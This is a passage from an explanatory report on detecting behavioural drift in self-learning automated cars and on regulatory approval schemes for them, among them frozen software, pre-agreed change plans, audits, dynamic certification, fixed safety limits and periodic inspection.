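The method assumes that a scene is normal if the car handles it. Stocco and Tonella warn that this could make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a car gets through light rain by luck. The monitor adds the rainy images to its examples of normal driving, and then rates somewhat heavier rain as less unusual. This loss of sensitivity did not occur in their experiments, but they say the link between the driving system and the monitor needs more study.

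The same problem arises with following gaps. Suppose a monitor gives a warning when today's average gap is at least 0.1 seconds below the average of the previous 30 days. A car that shortens its gap by 0.002 seconds a day is never more than about 0.03 seconds below that average. After 300 days, its gap has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4 seconds without a warning. A monitor that always compared the car with the approved version would have given one after 50 days.

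Gradual change can also be deliberate. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) warns that an attacker could make a shift more gradual to delay its detection. An owner who wants a more aggressive car could also delay detection by teaching it in small steps.

*LargeMonitor* (2026) addresses part of the problem by describing incoming images with a large pretrained network, which is less sensitive to changes in the model that is learning. But it still measures change against a recent baseline, so a slow enough change might also go undetected.

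In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train their monitor on collisions instead of on usual behaviour. They tested it with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in simulated highway traffic and at a simulated intersection. The monitor reads messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. A search program then looks for scenarios in which the monitor is wrong, simulates more of them and retrains the monitor on the results.

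With the threshold set to allow about 5% false positives, this retraining raised the share of dangerous moments that the monitor recognised from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection. An autoencoder based on the earlier design that Stocco and Tonella had improved recognised only 11.1% on the highway and 23.4% at the intersection. However, this autoencoder read Apollo's internal messages instead of camera images. Even before retraining, the new monitor typically warned 4.2 seconds before a crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before one at the intersection.

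Even if crashes were frequent, this monitor would not learn to treat them as normal, because the simulator labels every collision as dangerous. But the monitor predicts collisions and does not measure drift, so if a car's following gap shrinks from 2.0 seconds to 1.4, it will raise no alarm until a crash seems close.

### False alarms

A low false-positive rate can still mean many warnings. Apollo's messages in these tests arrived 20 times a second, so a rate of 5% means one falsely flagged moment per second on average. When any warning during a scenario was counted, Cheng and colleagues' initial monitor caught all 25 highway crashes in the test. Its reported precision of 37.3% means that it also gave a warning in 42 of the 50 scenarios that ended safely. A stricter threshold reduced this to 30 of 50, but the monitor then missed four crashes. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so ordinary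 driving should produce fewer warnings, but passengers would not tolerate a car that braked for each one.

Some systems require several detectors to agree. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) combines tests for changes in the average, changes in the shape of a distribution and unusual combinations of values, and reports drift only when all three detect it. If the tests were independent and each gave a false alarm 5% of the time, all three would do so at once in only about one in 8,000 checks. But if each detected 80% of real changes, all three would detect only 51% of them.

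The consequences of a false alarm matter as much as the false-alarm rate. Replaying some recordings unnecessarily takes an engineer a little time, but a mistaken emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash. Detecting drift seldom requires a decision within seconds, so a manufacturer can set a more sensitive threshold for review than for braking. Someone still has to review the flagged examples, and Davalas and colleagues rely on a human expert to label them because, when the driver and the model disagree, the driver may be the one who is wrong.

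### Who holds the data

The manufacturer usually holds the archived software, the current weights and the recordings, and it has the most to lose if they reveal a problem. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume that companies will not show an independent assessor their detailed results. They propose that the company carry out most tests itself and report each result only as fail, acceptable, fair or good. The assessor would then repeat some of the tests on the physical car as a check.

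Such ratings are too coarse to reveal much drift. If "good" means stopping at least five metres from a pedestrian, a car that used to stop nine metres away and now stops six metres away keeps the same rating. The assessor would need the measurements, or at least the change in each one since approval. De Gelder and Op den Camp also suggest that, after approval, companies should have to upload detailed driving data so others can monitor the vehicle's behaviour.

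Detailed data creates a privacy problem. Recordings from the car can show where its owner lives and whom they visit, and include pedestrians who never agreed to be recorded. A learned driving profile is also a record of someone's habits. Marko and colleagues list data protection under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, among the issues that improving cars after sale will raise, but do not discuss it further.

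One compromise is for the car to compare the two versions itself and send only the number of disagreements and the conditions in which they occurred. It could keep short recordings of the largest disagreements for a fixed time, so that an authorised investigator could view them. The authority would rely on the car's calculations, and would need the file check to confirm that nobody had altered the comparison program.

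### The five cases

The table shows how the methods apply to the cases from the first section, assuming that the file check covers settings and learned data and that the approved version in the side-by-side comparison keeps its approved settings.

| Case | File check | Unfamiliar-input detector | Scenario replay | Side-by-side comparison | Crashes and near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged software meets snow | Matches, so no drift | Probably gives an alarm | No change in results, apart from chance | Versions agree | May rise because of the snow |
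| B: retrained software goes to every car | Mismatch until the manufacturer approves the new files | Does not respond to the change in policy | Finds failures in the scenes it includes | Finds changed decisions in the scenes the cars meet | Can reveal a large change in a big fleet |
| C: one car learns a driveway | Mismatch, but no sign of what changed | Probably no alarm | Misses it unless the set includes that driveway | Finds a difference on the driveway | Too few miles |
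| D: the owner selects a faster profile | Shows whether the evidence covered the profile | Probably no alarm | Finds changes if the tests use that profile | Finds changed decisions | Useful only if many owners choose it |
| E: the owner installs outside software | Mismatch, unless the new software fakes the result | May no longer be running | Possible only with a copy of the software | May no longer be running | Too few miles, unless many cars use the same software |

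## Approval schemes for vehicles that keep changing

Once a change in a car's driving policy has been detected, someone must still decide whether the car may go on driving itself. Requiring full approval for every change delays repairs. If the authority leaves the decision to the manufacturer, nobody outside the company examines the new version before it reaches the road. Engineers and regulators have suggested several schemes between these two. Most are still proposals, and the closest working examples come from medical devices and driver assistance.

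### Freezing the software

The strictest scheme forbids the car from learning after approval. The manufacturer fixes the network's weights before the approval tests and builds the car so that it cannot change them. The manufacturer can still collect recordings and train a new network in its data centre, but it must send each new version to the authority and wait for an answer before releasing it.

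The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, already works in roughly this way with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it approved in April 2026. Tesla has to check every software update with RDW beforehand, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*. On its own track and on public roads, RDW tested an update that tightened monitoring of drivers' attention, and found no negative or unforeseen effects, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

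Delaying an update that repairs a known fault allows more crashes to happen. Suppose the fault causes one crash in 10 million miles, which a fleet of 10,000 cars covers in a month. Three crashes then happen during a three-month review. Suppose also that one update in five introduces a new fault, which would cause 20 crashes before the manufacturer withdrew the update. Releasing updates without review would then cause an average of four crashes per update. A review that catches every bad update is therefore worth the delay, but one that catches only half prevents an average of two crashes, fewer than the three that happen during the review.

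An authority can avoid much of the risk from an unrepaired fault by restricting the car while it examines the repair. In the spring of 2026, Waymo itself limited its cars' freeway driving until it had changed how they handled closures. A restriction can take effect quickly because it needs no new policy. Passengers lose some trips in the meantime, and owners lose personal adaptation altogether, because a car whose behaviour is frozen cannot learn their driveway.

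### Agreeing on changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers of medical devices seek approval in advance for planned changes. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its device can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. It also states whether a change will reach every device or adapt individual devices to the hospital or patient using them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

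A carmaker's plan for Case B, the fleet-wide snow update, might permit retraining only on snow recordings. Each new version would have to pass every pedestrian scenario that the approved version passed, keep at least the approved following gap, and run in 1% of the fleet for a month before the other cars received it. If a version failed, the carmaker would discard it or apply for a normal approval.

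Repeated attempts make such tests less reliable. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer trains 20 unsafe versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To reduce this risk, the plan can limit the number of attempts, require the manufacturer to report failures, and require new scenarios for each attempt. It should also require every version to be compared with the one the authority originally approved, because a series of small permitted changes could otherwise add up to a large one.

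The authority must also foresee which behaviour the retraining might damage, which is harder. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training one planner on standing still in traffic harmed its driving in the six other groups of scenes. A plan that tested only the new skill would have missed this. The problem is simpler for medical software in one respect, because a program that marks tumours on a scan does not affect the next scan, whereas a car that brakes differently changes the traffic it must then respond to.

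The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning after sale. Under Article 43(4) of the text adopted in 2024, a change needs no new conformity assessment if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the first assessment and the technical documentation.

Carmakers generally cannot rely on the AI Act's rule on planned changes. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* describes how the EU approves vehicles under separate laws, mainly the Type Approval Regulation and the Vehicle General Safety Regulation. The 2024 text of the Act exempts AI systems covered by those laws from most of its provisions, including Article 43. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, but the rule on planned changes is not one of those requirements. One requirement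 that does concern learning is that developers reduce the risk of a system's biased outputs influencing its later inputs. If the EU wants to let carmakers agree changes in advance, it will probably have to provide for this in vehicle law.

### Auditing the manufacturer

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a lighter procedure to the UN's expert group on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which summarised the presentation, each manufacturer would run an AI management system, a set of organisational procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles in use. Manufacturers would need this in addition to their existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and presumably an authority would audit it in the same way. Authorities would then not need special test procedures for each AI product or have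 to re-approve model updates.

The Dutch reasoning is that rules about a company's procedures can stay the same when the technology changes. A test written for one kind of network may not suit the next, but any manufacturer can explain who checks its training data and who may stop a release. Workload is another argument for the proposal. If twenty manufacturers each released an update every two weeks, an authority would receive 520 a year, or about two every working day.

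But a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a bad network. An audited procedure that relied on path error would have passed the six PlanTF planners that drove worse after Li and colleagues retrained them. An auditor who understood the problem could require closed-loop tests, but then the scheme would again depend on someone writing technical requirements.

Existing rules require checks on both the manufacturer's organisation and the vehicle type. For cybersecurity, RDW first certifies the manufacturer's management system and then requires an assessment of the vehicle type. RDW's *Software updates* describes requirements at the same two levels for updates. The Dutch proposal would add to the checks on the organisation and remove a later check on the product, although RDW currently tests Tesla's updates itself.

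A dispute over that system also shows why an authority may want to drive the car itself and depend less on the company's figures. Reuters reported in June 2026 that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

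### Widening the permitted uses

Under Bakirtzis and colleagues' dynamic certification scheme, an authority approves a list of pairs, each made up of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb. It then adds or removes pairs as evidence arrives.

Testing has three stages. In early-phase testing, engineers work in a laboratory or with a mathematical model, sometimes before anyone has built the system. In transitional testing, they put the system into real environments under close control and look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system operates within its permitted pairs while the developer and authority monitor it, less closely as they learn more. The system can return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

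The worked example in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* involves a delivery drone and a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it must land where it is, and it may land on the robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so this is more likely in a city than in a suburb.

The authority can use the model to decide where to permit the drone, as an example with invented figures shows. Let *p* be the chance that the drone loses its connection on a flight, and suppose the robot is underneath in 1% of those cases, so that the chance of a collision is 0.01*p* per flight. If the authority accepts at most one collision in 50,000 flights, it can permit the drone wherever *p* is no more than 0.002, or one lost connection in 500 flights. It could therefore permit the drone in a suburb where the connection is lost on one flight in 1,000, but not in a city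 where it is lost on one in 50. The designer could still make the drone acceptable in the city by having it land only on prescribed rooftops, where it cannot hit the robot.

Bakirtzis and colleagues do this with a parametric Markov decision process. In this model, each action leads to the next situation with some probability, and engineers can leave uncertain probabilities as variables until they have measured them. For a car, the permitted contexts might begin with dry suburban streets in daylight and later include rain, night driving and motorways.

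The researchers compare their scheme to the way the FDA first approves a drug for limited uses and later widens the approval. But a drug keeps the same formula from one trial to the next. If a manufacturer retrains its network between stages, the evidence from suburban driving comes from a network the car no longer uses. Also, unlike participants in a drug trial, the other people on the road have not volunteered.

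Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that the FDA's procedures cannot be applied to software unchanged. Their scheme lets an authority send a retrained car back to transitional testing, or withdraw approval for one context, such as motorways, without banning the vehicle. It therefore handles cars that get worse as well as cars that improve, but each major retraining may mean restarting tests on easy streets.

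### Keeping part of the old safety case

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose transfer assurance, which aims to identify which evidence in a machine-learning component's safety case still holds after retraining. This could save manufacturers work. They say that current practice would require a complete new assessment after retraining, because even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects.

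The process starts before the car goes on sale. While writing the safety case, the manufacturer lists the assumptions behind it and builds a monitor for each important one. Tests might show, for example, that a network reads road signs less accurately in fog. A moisture sensor can then warn when the air is too damp for the measured accuracy to apply. A monitor can also check detections against the car's location. If the car detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, the detection is probably wrong.

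In one of their examples, a classifier is right 87% of the time and the car is expected to meet the relevant object once every 10 hours. That implies 0.13 errors per 10 hours, or one every 77 hours. If the car starts meeting the object every two hours, the same classifier makes an error about every 15 hours. Its accuracy has not changed, but the encounter rate assumed in the safety case no longer holds. A monitor that counts encounters should detect this.

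When a monitor raises an alarm, or when developers want to change the network, people assess which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may restrict the car's use instead of retraining the network. If they do retrain it, they repeat the affected parts of the assessment, update the safety case and build new monitors. For the snow update, the requirement to stop for pedestrians would stay the same, but they would need to replace the evidence about training data and driving performance.

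The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep most layers of a network fixed and train the rest. Keeping most of the approval evidence because most of the network is unchanged would be risky. In Li and colleagues' results, Diffusion Planner's driving collapsed after adapter training even though almost all of its original network stayed frozen.

A manufacturer can avoid this mistake by checking what each claim depends on, even when few weights have changed. If the part that detects pedestrians is frozen and receives the same input as before, its measured detection rate still holds. A claim that the car stops for pedestrians also depends on the retrained part, so it needs new tests. Transfer assurance would therefore save more work on hazard analysis and documentation than on driving tests. It also relies on engineers correctly identifying which parts each claim depends on,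 which is difficult in an end-to-end network.

### Fixed limits around a changing policy

Another way to keep evidence valid is to put a fixed program between the driving policy and the controls. Retraining may change the policy in any way, but the program overrides it if the car is about to break a limit.

A minimum following distance shows what this can guarantee. Suppose both vehicles drive at speed *v*, the car behind reacts after time τ and brakes at *b*, and the vehicle in front brakes at *c*. When *b* is no greater than *c*, the shortest safe distance is

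d = vτ + v²/(2b) − v²/(2c)

The first two terms are the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle in front covers while stopping. On the wet motorway in the earlier example, *v* is 30 m/s, τ is 0.5 seconds, *b* is 5 m/s² and *c* is 8 m/s². The limit is then about 49 metres, or a gap of 1.6 seconds. An owner could teach the car to follow at 1.8 seconds but not at 1.4. If the car starts no closer than the limit and brakes as assumed, it will stop in time whatever the network has learned, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove this again after every update.

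The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If worn tyres let the car brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 71 metres. If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, the car is immediately closer than the limit allows and can only widen the gap again. If the manufacturer retrains the network that gives the program its distances, that network needs new evidence before anyone can trust the limit.

Some evidence supports setting limits on following distance. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission presented results in October 2026 from a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, one could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to identify the crash about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883), compared with 50% by chance. This is partly to be expected, because that distance has to shrink before a rear-end collision.

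Limits can also restrain an owner's choices. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a set of changes requested by Tesla, including a lower cap on how far its driver-assistance software can exceed the speed limit in Europe. On a 100 km/h road, cutting the margin from 50% to 10% lowers the maximum speed from 150 km/h to 110. This shortens braking distance by about 46%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An authority can check such a cap much more easily than it can check everything a driver might do with the setting.

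But a policy can stay inside every limit and still drive worse. Suppose a car causes one rear-end crash and four other crashes in every 100 million miles, and a limit on how closely it can follow other vehicles prevents the rear-end crash. If retraining then makes the car worse at judging gaps at junctions, and the other crashes double to eight, it causes more crashes than the five it caused without the limit, even though it never follows too closely.

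Adding limits on a self-driving car's behaviour helps until the limits conflict. A rule that keeps the car on its own side of the road is sensible on almost every trip, but *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a car might have to drive briefly on the wrong side to avoid a crash. Engineers can write an exception, but then they need evidence that the car recognises when the exception applies.

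### Inspecting and retesting each car

Many countries already inspect the brakes, tyres and lights of individual cars at regular intervals. IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023) argues for extending these checks to automated driving. IAMTS is an association of organisations that test and certify vehicles, and CITA represents inspection authorities and companies, so some of their members would gain business from the proposal.

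One approach divides the checking of cars in use between three parties. The manufacturer monitors its product, the national authority checks vehicles on the market, and the owner brings the car to an independent inspector. The goal is for cars in use to cause no foreseeable and preventable injuries through their technical condition, resist cyberattacks and still meet the environmental terms of their approval. Methods under consideration include digital inspection, monitoring in the field and driving scenarios as part of the periodic inspection. The approach requires access to the vehicle's data.

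An ordinary inspection could find a misaligned camera or a file that does not match the approved version. To find out whether the car drives differently, the inspector would need something like a driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that require no knowledge of the vehicle's internal workings.

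The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driver's licence test. The car has to show basic skills, such as following another vehicle and responding when one cuts in, and each skill is tested in several cases of differing risk. The result of each case is whether a crash occurs. If an inspector repeated the same cases every year, they would notice a car that had started to fail the cut-in test. To catch smaller changes, they would also have to record distances and braking.

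Liu and colleagues justify testing basic skills with a study in which over 90% of crashes involving self-driving vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that an inspector who tested only unusual situations would miss the conditions in which most crashes happen. It doesn't show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since cars spend most of their time in them.

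Their other test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates how often the car would crash in normal traffic. Crashes are too rare to wait for, so the simulator makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens on one drive in 10,000 and the car crashes in 1% of those cases, giving one crash per million drives. If the simulator includes a cut-in on half of its drives, 10,000 drives should produce about 50 crashes. Each counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a real crash, so the estimate is

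50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million

Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million drives to produce as many crashes. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is, and a single crash rate can hide a fall in one kind of crash and a rise in another.

Inspectors can test a physical car on a track, but to run thousands of simulated drives they need a copy of its software and everything it has learned. Track capacity is also a problem, because testing a million cars a year would take 500 lanes if each test took an hour and each lane ran for 2,000 hours a year. An owner could also restore the original software the day before the inspection and remove it the day after. A protected log of every change to the car's files would make this harder to hide, and would let inspectors reserve the full driving test for cars that had changed.

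### Updating the rules themselves

Whichever scheme an authority chooses, it will need to change the tests as it learns from cars on the road. Perren, working at the British transport research company TRL, designed a procedure for this (*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, 2022). The procedure controls changes to the approval scheme, not to a vehicle's software.

Somebody identifies a possible change, plans it and assesses its effects on safety, cost and the organisations involved. A change board then reviews the plan. If the board agrees, the responsible team tries the change on a small scale, introduces it and monitors the result. One person, the change owner, manages the change throughout.

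Perren gives the example of monitoring data that show many rule violations near zebra crossings. The authority might respond by requiring more tests with pedestrians at such crossings before approval. It should first check whether the violations come from one manufacturer, which may be breaking the existing rules, or from several, which would suggest a gap in the rules. Even a problem seen in only one fleet may justify changing the rules if other fleets could foreseeably develop it.

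Perren warns that introducing new safety-case requirements too quickly could lead manufacturers to rush their redesigns and make their vehicles less safe. He would allow a simpler process for minor changes, though this leaves a less detailed record of who decided what.

### Four changes under each scheme

The table compares the schemes on the fleet-wide snow update (Case B) and on changes to one car: a learned driveway (C), a faster profile (D) and outside software (E). The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has run these schemes side by side.

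| Scheme | Cost | Speed of the fleet update in Case B | Can it cover one altered car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen software | High for each version | Slow | Prevents C, limits D to tested profiles, and can stop E if the car rejects unapproved files |
| Pre-agreed changes | High at first, then low | Fast within the plan | C and D if the plan includes them, but not E |
| Audited management system | Low for each update | Fast | Covers how the manufacturer designs C and D, but not E |
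| Step-by-step permission | High, because of supervised trials | Slow after major retraining | Poorly, since one car provides little evidence |
| Reused safety case | Moderate | Moderate | C and D if someone assesses the change, but not E |
| Fixed limits | High to develop, low for each update | Fast only for claims the limits fully support | C and D for the limited behaviour, while E may remove the limits |
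| Inspection and retesting | High for each car | Does not delay the update | C, D and E, but only as the car is on the day |

The cost of review per car depends on how many cars share a version. If reviewing the snow update costs €2 million and 100,000 cars receive it, the review costs €20 per car. The same review of how one car has learned to handle its owner's driveway would cost €2 million for that car alone. The cost of reviewing a faster driving profile can be shared, because the manufacturer can test it once for everyone who selects it. For behaviour that individual cars learn, an authority needs either limits that hold whatever the car learns or a test cheap enough to repeat on every car.

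Software from outside developers is the hardest case, because the original manufacturer did not make the change and the new developer may never have dealt with an approval authority. An idea the UK raised at the UN in October 2026 could eventually offer such developers a route to approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK and its approval authority considered approving an ADS as a separate technical unit, as regulators can already do for some vehicle parts. A supplier could then avoid repeating the full assessment for every vehicle type. The UK also listed difficulties, including how to divide the requirements between supplier and carmaker, what happens if one withholds information from the other, and who is legally responsible. Its suggested approach would still include validation in vehicles, so a developer would have to show that the software worked with a particular car's brakes and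 sensors.
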